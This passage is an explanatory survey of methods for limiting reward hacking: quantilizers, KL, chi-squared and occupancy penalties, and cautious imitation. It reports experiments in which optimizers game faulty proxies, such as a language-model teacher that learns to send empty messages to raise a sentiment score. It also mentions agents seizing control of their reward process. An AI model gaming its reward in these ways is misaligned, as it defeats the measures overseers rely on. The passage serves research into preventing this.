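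So quantilizing needs a large supply of options that are both better than average and harmless. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a boat-racing game has one. An agent trained on the game learned to circle for bonus points instead of finishing the race, but circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that accepted the lower score could draw from a wide range of winning strategies. If people can do well on a proxy only by cheating, there is no such range, and the designers need a better proxy.

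### Benefits that the proxy leaves out

Limiting expected cost does not limit how much worse a quantilizer can be than ordinary behaviour, because ordinary behaviour may bring benefits that the proxy omits. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* raised this problem, and Carey worked out when it matters.

He writes true value as V = U + I, where I is everything the proxy leaves out, good or bad. The demonstrations show that I is not too bad on average, so that its average under D is at least −h. If I is also never higher than some limit m, where m is at least zero, a quantilizer satisfies

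E[V] ≥ E[U] − h/q − m(1 − q)/q

where both averages are over the quantilizer's choices. When m is zero, the proxy leaves out only harms, and this is Taylor's bound again. The last term covers benefits that the quantilizer might lose. Take the burritos that change history for better or worse by 1,000 units with equal odds. Here h is 0 and m is 1,000, so with a q of 0.5 the formula allows I to average −1,000. That is what happens if the quantilizer keeps only the bad half.

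The best strategy depends on which limits the designers can assume.

| What the designers know about I | Strategy with the best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| It has an upper limit | Quantilize, with imitation as the special case q = 1 |
| It has only a lower limit | Either maximize U or imitate the demonstrations |
| It has no limit in either direction | Imitate the demonstrations |

If I has no limit in either direction, a quantilizer with a q below 1 can lose any amount. Like every strategy other than exact imitation, it takes some action more often than in the demonstrations and another less often. Suppose the more frequent action does enormous harm, the less frequent one brings an enormous benefit, and the two effects cancel out in the demonstrations. The designers could not detect the danger from the demonstrations' average, but the quantilizer would produce more of the harm and less of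 the benefit.

An upper limit seems reasonable for narrow tasks where the proxy mainly omits ways to go wrong, such as poison in a burrito. It is much harder to justify for actions with large, lasting effects on the world, where people's ordinary behaviour may do a lot of good that nobody has thought to measure.

### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty proxies. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep moving forward without falling, but the proxy rewards a forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and earns points indefinitely.

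| Game | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q at 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

The results cover q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the method description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. In all three games, the quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizer. But plain imitation also avoided the maximizer's failures, and quantilizing clearly beat it only in Hopper.

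Quantilizing did best in Hopper, but the theory would have predicted Video Pinball. That is the only task where the omitted part of the reward has an upper limit, because the penalty can't be positive. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems don't account for. The systems saw only samples from the base distribution, and they learned to imitate the selected part imperfectly. The amount of data probably matters too, since the best 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car.

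Everitt and colleagues ran a simpler test in a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four other squares were worth 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01 after a million steps because it had settled on the false square. Agents that picked at random among squares with rewards above a threshold averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good square, these agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Their results varied widely from run to run, since an agent that picked the false square stayed there.

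Later tests of quantilizers seem to be rare, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule on simulated robots. A robot model proposed 75 short sequences of actions at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. The rule then drew one at random, with a probability that rose exponentially with its score. Unlike a quantilizer, this rule can still put nearly all the probability on a single candidate that scores far above the rest.

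When the faulty simulator made the robot arm respond too strongly, the best setting for safety raised the share of tasks completed safely from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered the share of episodes with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. Without any selection, these shares were 43.8% and 10.3%. When the error was noise in the predicted positions of objects, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every kind of error, and Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest.

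They also counted how often selection picked an action that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. For the same set of decisions, the count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. It grew far more slowly than the worst-case limit for best-of-N, which rises 15-fold over that range.

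## Penalize departure from typical behaviour

A quantilizer fixes in advance how much likelier any option may become. Developers of language models mostly use a softer restriction, which penalizes a model for departing from ordinary behaviour but still allows it. The base distribution is usually the output of an earlier version of the same model, often one trained to imitate human answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained further to raise the reward model's score, which is the proxy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models that over-optimize this score tend to produce nonsense, and the most popular safeguard as of 2026 is a penalty on KL divergence.

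### The penalty and its solution

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x, and π(x) for the probability after training. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Training maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the average is over the trained model's outputs and β sets the price of departure. The solution is a tilted version of the base distribution:

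π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(U(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional β of proxy score multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by e (about 2.7). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the score as the evidence.

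*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for U and substituting it into the objective gives

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly. That policy is a corner of the space of distributions. The penalty moves the solution into the interior, because as an output's probability approaches zero, the penalty saved by adding a little more grows without limit. Every output that the base model could produce therefore keeps some probability. (With a fixed KL budget instead of a price, the solution is still a tilted distribution, but it normally uses up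 the whole budget.)

An interior solution can still be bad. In the earlier example, plans score 1, 5 or 10. Plans that score 10 are worth −100, and the others are worth their scores.

| β | Plans that score 1 | Plans that score 5 | Plans that score 10 | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tilting | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 14.1% | 0.2% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 22.8% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
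| 2 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 5.2% | −2.6 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | −54.3 |

No value of β gets the average above about 1.33, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 reached 3.95. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of both higher-scoring groups by the same factor. Exponential tilting always multiplies the probability of the 10s, which are the disasters in this example, by a larger factor than that of the 5s.

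The penalty does better in the 100-feature example. Tilting moves the average of the first feature from 0 to 1/β and leaves the other 99 features alone, a departure of 1/(2β²) nats. The best setting departs by 8 nats and gives an average true value of 3.20, compared with 3.84 for the best quantilizer. Beyond 32 nats, the result is worse than a random draw.

### What a KL budget guarantees

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, so the target acts as a budget of K nats. If a bad event has probability p under the base model, how likely can training make it within that budget?

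Call the new probability s, and sort all outputs into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. Grouping outputs can't increase KL divergence, so

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The left side equals s log(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability s. That entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

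s ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

If a disaster has a base probability of one in a million and the budget is 10 nats, the limit on its probability is about 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%, so a model could stay within its budget and still cause the disaster three times out of four.

Capping the probability ratio at e^10, about 22,000, would limit the same event's probability to about 2.2%. A quantilizer with a q of e^−10 obeys this cap, and its KL divergence is also at most 10 nats. But a KL divergence of 10 nats doesn't imply the cap, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and a logarithm grows slowly. To guarantee the 2.2% limit by restricting KL alone, the designers would have to lower the maximum KL to about 0.2 nats.

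The worst case arises only if training rewards the event, so a penalty is most dangerous when the proxy gives its highest scores to the outputs people most want to avoid.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero, if the proxy's scores under the base model have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy when the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

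Suppose that, before training, the probability of an output scoring above t is 1/t³. A score above a million then occurs once in 10^18 outputs. If training raises this to once in 100,000, the average proxy score increases by about 15, while the KL divergence increases by only about 0.0003 nats. Producing scores above a billion once in 100 million outputs gives the same increase in average score, but adds only about 0.0000004 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme outputs. Nothing limits the average score, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

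Nearly all the model's outputs stay the same, so if true value has a light tail, its average stays close to the base model's no matter how high the proxy rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When scores have light tails, extreme scores are so rare that raising the average substantially requires a large KL divergence from typical behaviour. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 10 requires at least 50 nats, whichever outputs the model favours. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

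The independence assumption matters, as one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples shows. True value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet as the minimum accepted score keeps rising, the average true value of accepted outcomes eventually falls back and approaches 0, because high scores come more often from large errors than from high true value.

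Heavy tails make the catastrophic policies possible, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain penalty, the proxy score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which may allow true value to rise. They are more worried about a fixed divergence budget. In their informal model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy score is large, the AI loses less by giving up quality than by exploiting the proxy less often, so they expect quality to fall to about the base level.

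Bounding the proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward removes its incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

The two reward models that seemed mostly light-tailed were Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

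Random samples provide little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would produce it with a probability of roughly e^−1340. A model that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03, so an optimizer penalized for divergence would have very little reason to use it.

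This is encouraging, but it covers only two small models, and the search could reach only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Other researchers have measured true quality falling as optimization increases, which light-tailed errors independent of true value can't explain. If errors and true value depend on each other, as Kwa and colleagues suspect, the danger in current systems comes less from heavy-tailed errors than from the tendency of answers with inflated scores to be bad, as in the 100-feature example.

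### Chi-squared divergence

Kwa's forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how much likelier any action may become, as a quantilizer does, since that still yields some true value under heavy-tailed error. Chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the cap and KL. It is the base model's average of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²]

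Because it squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm, an output that becomes 1,000 times likelier costs far more.

All three measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses in place of KL. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. A chi-squared budget limits a bad event's probability to p + √(pχ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The table sets each divergence to 10 nats.

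| Base probability of the event | Limit with KL | Limit with chi-squared | Limit with a cap on the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 77% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

Under KL, making the event a million times rarer to begin with only halves the limit.

The shape of the solution also depends on the divergence. With a chi-squared penalty, an option's probability ratio is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and options below the threshold get no probability. As the order of the divergence rises, the ratios above the threshold become more equal, until the solution is a quantilizer. For the plans that score 1, 5 and 10, the best chi-squared solution has an average true value of 2.67, about halfway between KL's 1.33 and the quantilizer's 3.95. Like the quantilizer, it lies on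 a boundary, so being in the interior is not what makes a solution safe.

There is also a statistical reason to prefer chi-squared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the base model to a new policy. In its simplest form,

average error under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error under π₀)

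The designers can estimate the mean squared error from ordinary data if they can get people's judgments of true value. In the 100-feature example, this error is about 0.000012, so for a policy with 1 + χ² = 1,000, the average overstatement of true value is at most 0.11. The KL solution that uses 8 nats has a chi-squared divergence of nearly 9 million, so the same formula gives no useful bound for it.

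Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the usual KL term. If the reward has a range of R, the KL solution can make an output up to e^(R/β) times likelier, while their combination limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. When R is ten times β, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. In one of their examples, the base model gives a mediocre answer half the time and, with a probability of 5% each, an excellent answer or a worthless one. The training data happen to include neither rare answer, and the learned reward swaps them. With β at 0.2, the KL solution gives the worthless answer 53% of the time and the combined solution about 15%. (The same β is a heavier penalty with the extra term, so some of this caution would also have come from raising β. But Huang and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, no β gives the KL method a comparable guarantee.)

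Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the proxy's tail heavy by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order. A stronger reward model stood in for true value. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The two scores were more steadily related under higher-order divergences. But the penalty weight β was 1 throughout, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than KL, so the heavier penalty may account for part of the improvement.

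*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also calls KL insufficiently robust. But practice has changed less than theory. According to the RLHF textbook, many alternative penalties have appeared in one version of a model and disappeared from the next.

### Penalizing unusual states

A penalty on actions has the same weakness as every step-by-step check, which is that small departures can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent takes the random walk from earlier and shifts each step by 0.1 to the right. The penalty is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 10,000 steps the end point has moved by 1,000, or 10 standard deviations.

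Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. In one of their test environments, a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal action by action, but it drives the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which changes the occupancy measure.

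Their guarantee assumes that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is then at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With r at 0.9, χ² at 1 and g at 0.8, true reward rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is still only 0.8, the formula no longer rules out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

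The formula requires that the policy never enter a state that the base policy never enters, because χ² would otherwise be infinite. It does not guarantee that an improvement exists. If designers know r, they can use the formula to tell when a policy they already have is safe.

The experiments compared penalties in five environments. Higher numbers are better, and each penalty has its best weight.

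| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
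| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the first column. In glucose control, only the occupancy penalty improved much on the base policy, and its result was close to that of training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty recovered little of the possible gain. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the last row compares only KL with chi-squared, and the difference is small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

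The method is harder to use than the table suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do. And nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly, so they trained a network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. That network is a learned typicality detector, though it has an advantage over one trained only once because training updates it as the policy changes.

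Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but maximize reward under the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. This gives a different lower limit:

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example where r is 0.9, it guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.40. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw's method across five environments, and higher, less variable average returns over a wide range of correlations. They trained for the worst case, so the average returns are better evidence that the change helps. They also found that robustness depends heavily on estimating the occupancy measure accurately.

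### When no penalty weight works

Any of these penalties can also suppress good behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that limits on the probability of each token restrict training too much and lead to worse models. A looser penalty allows reward hacking, so designers need a weight in between.

There may be no penalty weight that allows a real improvement and still rules out a hack. Suppose a reference policy has a proxy reward of 10. A real improvement gets 12 at a divergence of 2 from the reference, and a hack gets 50 at a divergence of 3. The improvement beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of divergence is less than 1, and it beats the hack only if the penalty is more than 38.

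In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for this problem in four small grid environments. They trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy that learned from the true reward, then checked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the true-reward policy first. They turned what each agent had learned into a policy in two ways. One spreads probability over the actions according to their estimated value, and the other takes the action with the highest estimated value about 95% of the time. The table gives the share of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed.

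| Environment | Spread over actions, either divergence | Mostly best action, KL | Mostly best action, chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box Moving | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, an agent's true reward per step is 1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock, but a switch makes the proxy reward 10 for a rock. No weight on the penalty for departing from typical behaviour worked in any run.

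The test considers only three policies, so optimizing with a penalty might still have produced a fourth that was safer than the hack and better than the reference. But the test still explains why results differ so much between environments. A penalty depends on how far a policy departs from the reference, regardless of why. It favours a real improvement over a hack only if the hack diverges enough more from the reference to offset its extra proxy reward. A better divergence measure can't ensure this when the good policy is itself unusual.

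## Imitate a trusted demonstrator

A KL penalty keeps an optimizer close to a base policy, which imitates the behaviour of a person or group called the demonstrator. People usually trust the demonstrator, but the penalty measures distance from the imitation.

To build an imitator, designers record what the demonstrator does in many situations and train a model to predict the next action. A Bayesian imitator does this with a large collection of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Language models don't keep a collection of weighted candidates, but training them to predict human text similarly aims to give a high probability to what people wrote.

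Suppose a cook never puts castor beans in a burrito, and the imitator starts out treating every possible frequency of castor beans as equally likely. After 998 burritos without them, it gives the next burrito a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing them. That is a good prediction, with KL(cook‖imitator) only 0.001 nats. An optimizer that adds castor beans with probability 1 in 10 is about 0.37 nats from the imitator, well within a budget of 10 nats, but it is infinitely far from the cook.

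Training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(optimizer‖imitator) small. But as *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out, these together do not in general limit KL(optimizer‖demonstrator).

### Behaviour the imitator can't rule out

The main theorem in the same paper concerns situations the demonstrator has never faced. The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable model and gives a model with an n-bit program a starting weight of 2^−n. Simple models therefore start with far more weight than complicated ones.

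Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the proxy, ξ the imitator, h the history so far and ξ(h) the probability that the imitator gave to that history. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and v any expected score below the best achievable. Then there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits

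The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and a few other instructions. It doesn't depend on the event, the time or how far ahead the agent plans. (The published formula divides the right side by log 2, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.) The left side is the total divergence over the agent's remaining lifetime, whatever it goes on to observe. So once something simple happens for the first time, the agent can pursue the proxy almost perfectly while its total divergence stays within a fixed limit, however safe the demonstrator is.

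Call the right side Δ. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any model of the demonstrator and build a variant that behaves identically until E happens and pursues U from then on.
2. The variant's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no demonstration before then can favour one over the other.
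4. Every model has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it.

The last step bounds the probability ratio itself, and therefore the KL divergence. The theorem therefore also applies to a cap on the ratio, such as a quantilizer's. A cap of 2^Δ or higher also permits π.

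The third term in the formula is the hardest to interpret. The search procedure needs a target at which to stop, which the proof expresses as v × ξ(h). Since v can be any score below the maximum, the optimizer can often choose it to make the product a simple number, though this may lower the score.

The size of Δ partly determines how worrying the theorem is. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but even a compact search program would probably take hundreds of bits. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, so the theorem doesn't show that such a tight budget fails. It also shows only that the agent can get a high proxy score, which is harmful if the highest scores require harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider a real-world agent that can secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the process that sets its reward.

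They also considered replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some options to others. That would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. A limit of 0.1 would let the optimizer move a tenth of the probability to the highest-scoring course of action, even if the demonstrator never takes it. Under a KL penalty, the optimizer can't do anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

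### Why more demonstrations help slowly

The formula doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so more data help only by making the events that haven't happened yet harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in an adult's last month with the simplest one in a baby's second month.

Simple new events never run out, though, and an optimizer that doesn't need to act soon can imitate the demonstrator until one occurs. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. For example, a very short program can compute 10^100, so "step 10^100 has arrived" is a simple event that lies ahead of any realistic dataset.

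An agent with a limited life can't wait that long, so this result overstates what waiting can achieve. But an optimizer that doesn't wait can use the number of the next step instead. Describing a number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. Going from a million recorded steps to a billion raises this bound by about 11 bits, or less than 8 nats. The cook's imitator improves at a similar rate, since a thousand times as many burritos raises the penalty for adding castor beans to the next one by 6.9 nats.

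Real datasets seem to have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have collected an enormous amount of data.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test whether this happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

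At first they used a fixed penalty per token, as the industry does, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty stopped mattering, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built a hard limit into the policy of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned much less than in the others.

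The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tend to draw empty replies from the student. The classifier scores these replies as neutral, at 0.5, and the exchanges are so short that many fit into one episode. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the pattern. Mixtral itself then predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. The teacher also used some of its budget to switch from double to single spacing, which left room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of it trying to establish the same pattern and had moderate success.

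OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
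| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If a policy stays within 10 nats of the base model and always produces some behaviour, the base model must produce that behaviour at least once in about 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained teacher is probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, though nobody can measure that distance directly.

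The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer using a small budget to switch a predictive model to simple behaviour that the model then continues. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple because it is optimal for a simple proxy, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their base model and training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. A different reward might have favoured some more useful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often a budget of this size leads to bad results.

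A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compared the result to adversarial images, in which small changes to a picture cause a classifier to make a large error. The commenter suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, such as token by token and in a summary of the whole conversation. This check might well catch a silent teacher, since a summary would make the silence obvious. But it would also need a model of normal summaries, and that model could have gaps too.

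### Total and per-token divergence

In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The teacher uses its budget mainly to start the pattern, and in a longer episode more of the conversation comes after that point.

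Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. If an agent is allowed to average 0.05 nats per token over a task of 100,000 tokens, its total divergence can reach 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. Under the theorem, that is enough for the agent to switch to any behaviour that a 900-byte program can describe, which may well include a simple search procedure.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

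The imitator differs from the demonstrator because it averages its models' probabilities, so one model that gives castor beans some probability is enough to make them possible. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that takes the minimum of those probabilities instead. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by current weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
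2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It draws an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

The imitator learns from each answer, so its models' predictions gradually converge and it queries the demonstrator less often. There is no separate training period, and the environment never has to reset after a mistake.

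In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each choice and each client, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. At one point in a run, the plausible models assigned one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

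A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the correct set. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. That is about 4% of the steps with a client request, since most steps had none.

The guarantees depend on the imitator keeping the true model of the demonstrator among the plausible ones. If that model starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, for example, that probability is at least 99.9%. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's probability for any action, so the imitator won't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

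### How often it asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and A the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A × (24/w + 12)/α³

Because the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever, but it may never stop asking completely. For example, if its chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

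The formula gives little idea of the actual number of questions. For the travel agency, where α was 10^−14, s is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better one is possible. They suggest having the demonstrator act alone at first, which can quickly raise the true model's weight if the other models soon make wrong predictions.

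### Events the demonstrator would rarely cause

Now take any event that could happen within t steps, such as a client leaving, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator made every choice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda limit its probability when the imitator acts. They assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. With y = t²s/(27p), the probability that the event happens while the true model remains plausible throughout is at most

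t²s / (log y − 3 log log(1 + y^(1/3)))³

The limit approaches zero as p does, and the theorem doesn't require anyone to say which events are bad or how bad they are. However, the limit shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. In an easy case with two actions, half of the starting weight on the true model, an α of 0.01 and 100 steps, the limit drops below 1 only if p is less than about 10^−4,600.

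Over short periods, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. At each step, the imitator's own choice gives an action at most the demonstrator's probability, and asking for help can add at most the same amount again. Each action is therefore at most twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so over t steps the event becomes at most 2^t times as likely, as with a step-by-step limit where k is 2. For 100 steps, that is about 10^30 times. This is a worst case, since the imitator rarely asks for help once its models agree, but neither limit is reassuring about a one-in-a-billion accident. The guarantee is strongest for things the demonstrator would never do.

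### A penalty at least as strict as the demonstrator's

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator as the base policy for an optimizer. Write μ for the demonstrator and ν for the imitator's own probabilities, without the part that it reserves for asking. As long as the true model stays plausible, ν is never greater than μ. Lowering a base probability can only increase the logarithm of the ratio, so for any policy π,

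KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

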